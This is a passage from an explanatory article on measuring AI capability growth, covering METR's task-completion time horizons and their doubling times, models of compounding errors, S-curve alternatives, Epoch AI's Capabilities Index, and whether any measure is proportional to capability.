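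A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person who is new to the project, not how long the model runs. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. People who already know the project can also be much faster. In a small test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that counts as two hours long might therefore take someone who knows the code between 7 and 24 minutes.

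METR counts only work that people can't easily split up. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people or 1,000 copies of a model could each take one. The time horizon therefore leaves out most of the advantage of copying. It measures how long a sequence of dependent steps a model can complete. Under Amdahl's law, those steps limit how much a job can be sped up by dividing the rest among copies.

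### Doubling times in 2025 and 2026

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% time horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). METR also tried a straight line through the horizons themselves and a hyperbola, and both fitted much worse.

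In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and estimated the doubling time at 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Basis | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
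| March 2025 | Models from 2019 to 2025 | 207 days (6.8 months) | 3.4-fold |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Longer tasks added | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The change in tasks explains some of the acceleration. With the older tasks, METR had found a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 for nearly the same models. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, so the measured growth between them is faster. METR considers the new tasks better but acknowledges that they measure a slightly different quantity.

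But growth had also sped up on the older tasks. Their doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019 on, 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. The record therefore bends upward on a log axis, and a single exponential no longer describes all of it. A hyperbola bends this way, but so does a slow exponential followed by a faster one, and a few years of data aren't enough to tell which is right.

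The difference in doubling times greatly affects forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the seven-month trend to a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a central estimate of mid-2029. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from there, it would reach one working month in about April 2027.

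The 12-hour figure is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The data included only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is near or beyond the longest in the data, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 in version 1.1. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The November update added longer tasks partly for this reason.

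### Work that is harder to check

All the tasks in the original collection have automatic scoring, which real work rarely has. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved about as fast on these as on the tidier ones.

The November update tested judgement more directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report of the results. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

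These results show a large gap between the models' coding and their judgement in late 2026. They don't show how fast the gap is changing, because METR has no record of how earlier models did on the same tasks. A test on which every model scores zero also can't measure progress until one of them produces something useful.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though the time horizons themselves differed widely. In tests of video understanding, the time a person needed hardly predicted whether a model would succeed, so METR doubted that a time horizon meant much there. Horizons also appear to be far shorter on companies' own research work than on benchmarks, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*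 (2026).

### How small gains compound

A model can become slightly more accurate and yet finish much longer tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often have the skills for each step of a task and fail because they can't string enough steps together. Suppose that a single mistake ruins a task of n steps. As with the digits of a long sum, a model that gets each step right with probability p then succeeds with probability p^n, which falls to 50% when

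n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Success per step | 90% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed with a 50% chance | 7 | 69 | 138 | 693 | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a benchmark of single steps, but it makes the tasks the model can complete half the time ten times as long. When errors are rare, that length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, which falls tenfold here, from 1% to 0.1%.

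Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look as if it is slowing when it isn't. They gave models a complete plan and all the facts they needed, so that the only difficulty was carrying out many simple steps in a row. Larger models completed many more steps, even where smaller ones were almost perfect at a single step. Accuracy per step also fell as a task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had this problem too, but reasoning models were much less prone to it.

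In a simple model where errors compound across steps, the length of tasks an AI can complete grows exponentially only if its error rate per step falls by the same factor every year. If the error rate halves every seven months, task length doubles every seven months. A doubling time of 3.6 months means the error rate falls tenfold each year. If success per step instead rises by a fixed 0.1 percentage points a year, starting at 99%, growth is hyperbolic. Task length is 69 steps at first, 138 after five years, 693 after nine and infinite after ten.

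### A constant rate of failure

Ord proposed a version of this model in which steps are replaced by time. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far into the task it is. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% time horizon h as its half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h).

In Ord's model, an AI system with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 12.5% chance of completing a three-hour task. The formula also fixes the 80% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h·log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, for every AI system, where h is the system's 50% horizon. Because the formula has no other parameter to adjust, comparing this prediction with measured 80% horizons tests the model.

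The models fail this test. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for two later measurements, and they are also too low.

| AI model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
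| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

The next table compares the two curves for a model with a two-hour horizon. With a constant failure rate, the model would be better at short tasks and much worse at long ones than METR's fitted curves suggest.

| Length of task | 15 minutes | 24 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 92% | 87% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 3% |
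| Logistic curve, β = 0.86 | 86% | 80% | 64% | 50% | 36% | 20% |

The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, meaning that it succeeded about half the time, on average, on tasks of that length. But among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

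Such differences can produce the low ratio even if each task has a constant failure rate. Suppose an AI model has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the other half. Averaged over both kinds, its 50% horizon is 68 minutes and its 80% horizon is 14 minutes, a ratio of 0.20. Ord's model may be roughly right for one kind of task and still be wrong for a mix of them.

Agents also sometimes notice their mistakes and recover, which neither simple model allows for. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures involved repeating an action that hadn't worked, compared with 2 of 32 for the reasoning model o1. The most common failure for o1 was giving up too early.

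The choice of curve matters most to people who need high reliability. For the model in the table, a 99% chance of success would require tasks of no more than 1.7 minutes under a constant failure rate, and about half a minute under the logistic curve. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It finds that the 80% horizon is much shorter than the headline 50% horizon but has grown as fast, with a doubling time of 204 days in the original data.

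### Growth faster than compute

A doubling every 3.6 months means 12/3.6 = 3.3 doublings a year, or tenfold growth. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If compute alone set the time horizon through a power law, the exponent would have to be

ln 10 / ln 4.5 = 1.5,

so doubling the compute would multiply the length of tasks by 2.9. The original trend of 3.4-fold growth a year implies an exponent of only 0.8. A power law has a fixed exponent, and training compute didn't start growing much faster when the time horizon did, so something else must have changed.

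Better algorithms could account for part of the gap. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute, which includes algorithmic improvements, also grows tenfold a year. But this match would explain the acceleration only if algorithms had improved more slowly in the years before the acceleration.

The arrival in September 2024 of reasoning models, which use more reinforcement learning and give longer answers, fits the timing better. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on a machine-learning benchmark that gives models no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

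When models have to answer without writing out their reasoning, the length of the problems they can solve has only about doubled each year, instead of growing tenfold. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tasks and methods, but it suggests that much of the recent growth comes from models learning to make good use of more written steps.

This explanation makes the current pace seem less likely to last. Reinforcement learning is no longer cheap to expand, and if nothing replaces it as a source of growth, the doubling time could return to about seven months. The horizon would still grow exponentially, but more slowly, by a factor of 3.3 a year.

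### The S-curve challenge

Ge and colleagues think growth might level off, not just slow. They fitted their S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the curve's inflection point is in June 2025.

They also built a model in which a language model's basic ability and its reasoning are separate technologies that multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning).

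For a model without reasoning, the term in brackets equals 1. The paper compares how well three possible growth curves for the two technologies fit the existing data.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 |
| Product of two S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Product of two flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Product of two exponentials | 2,875 |

When horizons are measured in minutes, the single S-curve is typically off by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. But this measure favours the S-curve, because it gives almost all the weight to the latest models. A prediction of 20 seconds for GPT-2 would be ten times too high but off by only 18 seconds, while a 10% error for a model with a horizon of 160 minutes would be off by 16 minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for every model. The single S-curve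 also has the advantage of three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons aren't fair, and present their curves as a plausible alternative, not as a forecast.

METR says it hasn't seen any slowing in the growth of the time horizon, as there would eventually be on an S-curve. When the data cover only the early part of a logistic curve, tiny differences in them produce wildly different estimates of its ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

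Later models offer a better test. On METR's original tasks, the leading models released just before and after June 2025 had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. The single S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so its ceiling should be around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes on those tasks, although the lower end of its confidence interval was only 110. Three months later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on the newer tasks, with a lower end of 5.3 hours. The newer tasks gave longer horizons for recent models (55% longer for GPT-5), but raising the ceiling by 55% brings it to only 5.2 hours. The single S-curve was therefore wrong within about nine months of its supposed inflection point.

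Forecasters who expected exponential growth to continue also guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra expected AI to reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. By early March, she considered this forecast much too conservative.

The product of two S-curves is harder to refute than the single S-curve. The curve for basic ability passes its inflection point in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning passes its own in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then begins to flatten. METR's November update, in which the horizon was still growing exponentially, is evidence against this forecast too. That evidence is weaker than it is against the single S-curve, because the update used new tasks and covers only a few months after the combined forecast diverges from METR's exponential.

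Ge and colleagues also proved, more generally, that a product of S-curves whose inflection points come at equal intervals grows exponentially at first, then at a rate that falls as each technology matures, and levels off after the last one. In this simplified form, the product's percentage growth rate can never rise, because each S-curve's percentage growth rate only declines. Growth in METR's record has sped up, so fitting it requires a technology that adds little at first and then takes off, as reasoning does in the fitted formula.

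Their main point still holds even though their first curve failed. If each technology eventually levels off, exponential growth lasts only as long as developers keep finding new ones. They have done so at least once, with reasoning models, but no one can tell from past progress when they will find another.

### Errors in the human timings

METR's formula assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take with a flexible curve whose shape is determined by the data.

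The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To test their approach, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their two statistical models scored better than METR's method on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement was for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's confidence intervals. They also found that when an AI model tried the same task several times, it always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases. If attempts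 were independent, the figure would be about 60%. This is further evidence against a failure rate that depends only on time.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Their flat stretch does suggest that some of the growth after 2023 was easier than it looked, because models crossed that stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. But the horizon then rose about twelvefold in the year to Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.3 months, and all of that growth was beyond the flat stretch.

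The human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for this. For example, METR's average human times leave out failed attempts, and including them made horizons 28% to 47% longer. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the horizons are wrong by the same factor, the line on a log chart moves up or down without changing its slope.

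An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower. Kwa and colleagues found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults with estimated repair times. The horizon there seemed to double about every 70 days, probably in part because the estimates were too low for the easiest repairs, which made the early models' horizons too short and the rise since then too steep.

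Longer tasks could distort the time horizon in new ways. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond the 30 hours that METR's older tasks covered. If a month-long task is barely harder for AI than a week-long one, the time horizon will shoot up when models reach that range. If it is much harder, the horizon will seem to stall, even if models are improving as fast as before.

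## One score from many benchmarks

METR measures time horizons on a single collection of tasks, mostly in software, and the measurement becomes unreliable once models can finish the longest tasks. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines existing results on dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. The leading models' ECI scores have risen almost linearly since late 2024, while their time horizons have grown exponentially.

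### Floors and ceilings

A benchmark can only compare models that are neither too weak nor too strong for it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-2 was far better than the first GPT, but both would score 0% on it. Similarly, two models that are too strong for a benchmark both score close to 100%, even if one is better than the other. The range of possible scores can also be narrower than 0% to 100%, because guessing gets a quarter of the answers right on a multiple-choice test with four options, and a model can't get full marks if the answer key contains mistakes.

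Models now reach benchmark ceilings quickly. In December 2025, the paper listed FrontierMath's Tier 4 among the most difficult benchmarks and estimated that the hardest ones were still well beyond the best models. Within a year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on Tier 4, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. The next model can gain at most 0.1 percentage points on ARC-AGI-3, however good it is.

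### How the index works

Epoch AI gets round these limits by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones through the models that have taken both. It assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α its slope and σ the S-shaped function from METR's formula. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. For a score s, the formula implies

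α(C − D) = ln(s/(1 − s)),

which is the logarithm of the odds of success.

Suppose that four models have taken one or both of two tests.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| Q | 73% | 2% | 1 |
| R | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| S | Not taken | 88% | 4 |

We fix the scale by giving the easy test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The capabilities of P, Q and R are then the log odds of their scores on it, which are 0, 1 and 2. On the hard test, the log odds are about −4 for Q and −2 for R. Q and R differ by 1 in capability and by 2 in log odds, so the slope is 2, and R's result then gives a difficulty of 3. Model S has log odds of 2 on the hard test, so 2 = 2(C − 3) and its capability is 4. We can now compare P and S, although they have never taken the same test, and predict that S would score 98% on the easy test and P about 0.2% on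 the hard one.

The real calculation has too many numbers to solve by hand, and no solution fits them all exactly. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A computer adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the actual ones. According to Epoch AI, the index now draws on 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them.

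The unit is arbitrary, and so is the zero. The paper set both using WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, but the published index sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. If we give P 130 points and R 150 in the example, Q gets 140 and S gets 170. S's score was twice R's on the old scale but is only 13% higher on the new one. On both scales, the gap between R and S equals the gap between P and R.

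A single number also hides differences between skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field. For example, a model could score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall.

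### The record from 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026, and another to the ten record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6. The reasoning line also started almost 5 points higher, which equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

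| Model | Release | ECI | Value on the reasoning line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

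The last model, Claude Fable 5.2, was not part of the fit. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave it a record 174 points, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. That is 6 points above the fitted line, or about five months ahead of the trend. It is also 11.5 points above Claude Fable 5's score from five months earlier, which is twice the usual pace.

This could be the start of a faster trend, but the evidence is weak. The line's 90% prediction range for that week ran from about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the range expected without any change in pace. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined it at the top of the index within days, which makes it less likely that the result was luck, but two models from the same month can't establish a new slope. Scores also shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds data and repeats the calculation, and the line uses scores from 1 September.

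### Tests for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. It compared how well eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, predicted each measure. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors over the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

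The first three measures had accelerated. Fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions overall, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep. Several curves that bend steadily upward predicted nearly as well, so the data can't show whether progress switched once to a faster pace or keeps accelerating.

A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML V2, which allows no outside tools and gives models only five attempts at each problem. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The record from before reasoning models is also short, so a change in the trend could have gone undetected.

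The three positive results are less independent than they look, because the mathematics index uses several benchmarks that also count towards the ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had searched for a change of pace in the ECI's underlying data without using information about which models could reason. The best-fitting break was in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. The slope after it was 1.95 times as steep, just short of the twofold threshold for declaring an acceleration. Even that threshold was not very strict, since the same method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

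### Linear and exponential at once

The ECI's straight line and METR's exponential describe largely the same models. The paper compared its estimates of capability with METR's time horizons and found that

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

fitted well, with an R² of 0.85. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on the paper's scale and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts horizons of 3.8 and 181 minutes. METR had measured about 4 and 137.

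Capability is in the exponent, so adding a fixed amount to the index multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. METR's estimate in January 2026, for models released since 2023, was also 4.3 months.

The two methods use almost the same formula. METR's chance of success, σ(β(ln h − ln t)), is Epoch AI's formula with the logarithm of the model's horizon, ln h, as the capability, C, and the logarithm of the task's length, ln t, as the difficulty. METR's chart curves upward because it converts ln h back into hours. A chart of ln h would look much like Epoch AI's chart of C, which would also curve upward if it showed e^C instead.

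The two records could still have disagreed, because they use different tests and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used no information about dates or task lengths. Their agreement is good evidence that both measure something real about the models, but it doesn't show which axis is proportional to capability.

### Is any measure proportional to capability?

Gregory Lewis, a contractor for the research group Forethought, argued in August 2026 that no current measure of AI capability is a ratio scale, meaning one with a true zero. Saying that capability doubles every few months requires such a scale. Several measures have a true zero for something related to capability, such as correct answers or hours, but nobody knows how that quantity translates into capability. If one student gets six questions right on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first has 50% more correct answers, but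 it would be absurd to conclude that she is 50% better at mathematics.

Odds don't solve the problem. The first student's odds of a correct answer are 6 to 4 and the second's are 4 to 6, a ratio of 2.25. This is meaningful for those questions, but it doesn't measure mathematical ability. Even in chess, where odds work best, the top computers never lose to people, which makes their odds infinite, but few would call them infinitely better at the game.

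The time horizon seems more promising because hours have a true zero and measure something people care about. Lewis tests whether capability is proportional to the horizon by comparing Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 293 minutes, with its successor, Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. If capability were proportional, Opus 4.6 would have added 426 minutes' worth in about ten weeks, more than the 293 added from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

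METR's estimates at this length are very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the step was only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the argument doesn't depend on these two models. If the horizon is proportional to capability, every doubling adds as much capability as all earlier progress combined. On the ECI, the same update raised the score by 5.0 points, about four months of progress at the usual rate.

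Larger comparisons also depend on the scale used. Lewis calculates that, measured in hours, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On the paper's capability scale, it was 1.6 times as large, though the estimate for GPT-3 is based on little data. Many people found the later step less impressive.

Lewis suspects that the exponential arises because the time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder for them. A child might take weeks to solve a problem that a doctoral student in mathematics solves in an hour, but we wouldn't normally call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a steady rise in the difficulty a model can handle will produce an exponentially growing time horizon. Lewis accepts that time may instead be the right measure, and that our sense of ability may compress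 large differences, as our hearing does with loudness.

The ECI avoids the claim about ratios but still relies on the assumption that its steps are equal. The size of those steps depends on the choice of an S-curve. In the paper, a formula in which the score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the S-curve. Going from 50% to 73% is roughly the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95% on the S-curve, but more than three times as large a gain on the straight line.

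Lewis considers this a minor problem for the overall trend. The index correlates so closely with the models' rank order (about 0.97) that replacing each score with its rank gives a similar chart. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes all benchmarks follow the same kind of curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the data give only the order of the models. With stricter assumptions, including equal slopes for all benchmarks, a step on the index would have a definite meaning, but only as a change in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly.

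### Did new benchmarks create the 2024 acceleration?

Lewis also suggests that the acceleration in 2024 may come partly from the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, and most of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are particularly good at. If the mix of benchmarks shifts towards the strengths of the newest models, their scores on the index will rise faster even if their general ability isn't improving any faster.

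The new benchmarks' slopes are also about 1.5 times as steep on average, so they separate similar models more sharply. The ECI's formula allows for different slopes, so steepness alone would not distort the index if all the benchmarks followed the same type of S-curve. If they don't, the steeper slopes can show up in the index as faster progress.

The time horizon could have the same problem. METR's collection combines very short, single-step tasks with longer, many-step ones, and the record speeds up around the point where models move on to the longer tasks. Small gains in accuracy compound over many steps, so the longer tasks should separate models more sharply. WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark that doesn't combine two kinds of tasks in this way, and its record didn't accelerate.

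This explanation is plausible, but so far it predicts much the same pattern as Epoch AI's. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as the tests of reasoning and may have sped up progress in exactly the skills those tests measure. WeirdML V2 fits both explanations, because its restrictions on attempts and tools could equally have limited reasoning models.

The paper's own checks don't settle the question. Dropping benchmarks at random left the yearly gain close to the original figure in most cases. The paper also compared benchmarks on which leading developers report results with those on which they don't. Models appeared only 0.12 units more capable on the first group, about two and a half months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This makes it less likely that developers inflated the index by tuning models to well-known tests. However, both groups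 contained only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so the comparison can't show whether newer benchmarks favour newer models. A better test would give models from before and after 2024 the same broad set of tasks, with enough easy and hard ones to measure them all.

### The case for the index

Epoch AI claims less for its index than many people who cite it do. It says that a single score means nothing by itself, and that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. But it holds that the scale is linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. On this view, a steeper trend means faster progress.

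The best evidence for this view is that the index predicts results outside itself. It correlates with the logarithm of METR's horizon better than most individual benchmarks do, with an R² of 0.85 against a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data to compare. Within a family of models trained in the same way, capability also rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A scale with arbitrary steps would be unlikely to have such simple relationships with two other quantities.

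These relationships make the ECI a convenient scale, but replacing C with e^C would give equally simple ones, with capability following a power law in compute and in the time horizon. Lewis compares this to early thermometers. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so steps that were equal on a mercury thermometer were not quite equal on an alcohol one. Physicists resolved this by developing a theory of heat that didn't depend on either liquid, but AI researchers don't have an equivalent theory of capability.

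A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* defended the time horizon, arguing that a horizon of two hours describes something a model can do, whereas a score of 150 means nothing to someone who doesn't know the index. Epoch AI replied that the ECI covers a wider range of abilities, but acknowledged that it is abstract and has no human score for comparison.

### Time, money and cost per task

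One way around the problem is to measure something with natural units instead of capability. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of its speed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. If each model works through the tasks one after another, GPT-6 Astra successfully completes 1.09 tasks an hour, about twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.53.

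*Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports figures from Artificial Analysis, a testing company whose index combines nine sets of tests. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 65 points, but it averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. A company can compare the time and cost, but not the score, with an employee's time and pay.

Natural units describe a service, however, and a company can change the service without changing the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price per token. Turning it on changes the time and cost of a task but not the model. Cost per task also can't properly measure a new ability, because if last year's model could not do a job at any price, there is no earlier cost to compare with.

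Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad option. The price customers will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement, though not how much more capable the model is. Prices need careful interpretation because they also depend on competition and chip costs, but a dollar is at least the same unit for everyone.

### What changing the axis leaves intact

The table shows four leading models on three scales. The first is the ECI. The second doubles with every 5 ECI points, as the time horizon roughly does, and is set to 1 for GPT-5. The third is the score on a hypothetical benchmark where GPT-5 gets 50%.

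| Model | o1 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2024 | August 2025 | March 2026 | November 2026 |
| ECI | 142.7 | 150.0 | 158.6 | 174 |
| Doubling every 5 points | 0.36 | 1 | 3.3 | 28 |
| Score on the imaginary benchmark | 19% | 50% | 85% | 99% |

The models are spaced seven or eight months apart. On the ECI, the last step is the largest, at about 15 points, so progress has sped up. On the doubling axis, the last step is far larger than the others. On the benchmark, the last step is the smallest, at 14 percentage points, so progress seems to have slowed. All three rows contain the same information, because each can be calculated from either of the others.

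The order of the models is the same in every row. So is the date on which a model first passed a given level. GPT-5 was the first of the four to reach 150 points, which corresponds to 1 on the doubling axis and 50% on the benchmark. Stretching the vertical axis doesn't change time lags either. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026, a level that GPT-5.4 Pro had been the first to pass in March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind the frontier.

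These claims can still be wrong if the scores are wrong. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 scored less than a point apart, each with a margin of error of about ±3 points, so their order is uncertain. A different selection of benchmarks could also change the order, which relabelling the axis can't do.

Thresholds are most useful when they refer to a concrete achievement. Anthropic reported that during testing its new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, putting it in a form that a computer can check. But when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. An employer therefore can't tell from an ECI score of 174 whether a model can do a particular job.

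Whether capability grows linearly or exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. So does whether one model is twice as capable as another, whether one advance was larger than an earlier one, and whether capability sped up in 2024, because a suitable scale can turn any curve that keeps rising into a straight line. Claims about a named unit, such as the growth of the time horizon in hours, don't depend on how that unit relates to capability.

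## AI at work inside AI companies

AI developers use their own models for research every day, so they have records of how the models perform on tasks that were not designed as tests. OpenAI and Google published some of these records in 2026, and Anthropic let METR inspect a larger set. The records show how well benchmark results carry over to real work and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

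### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

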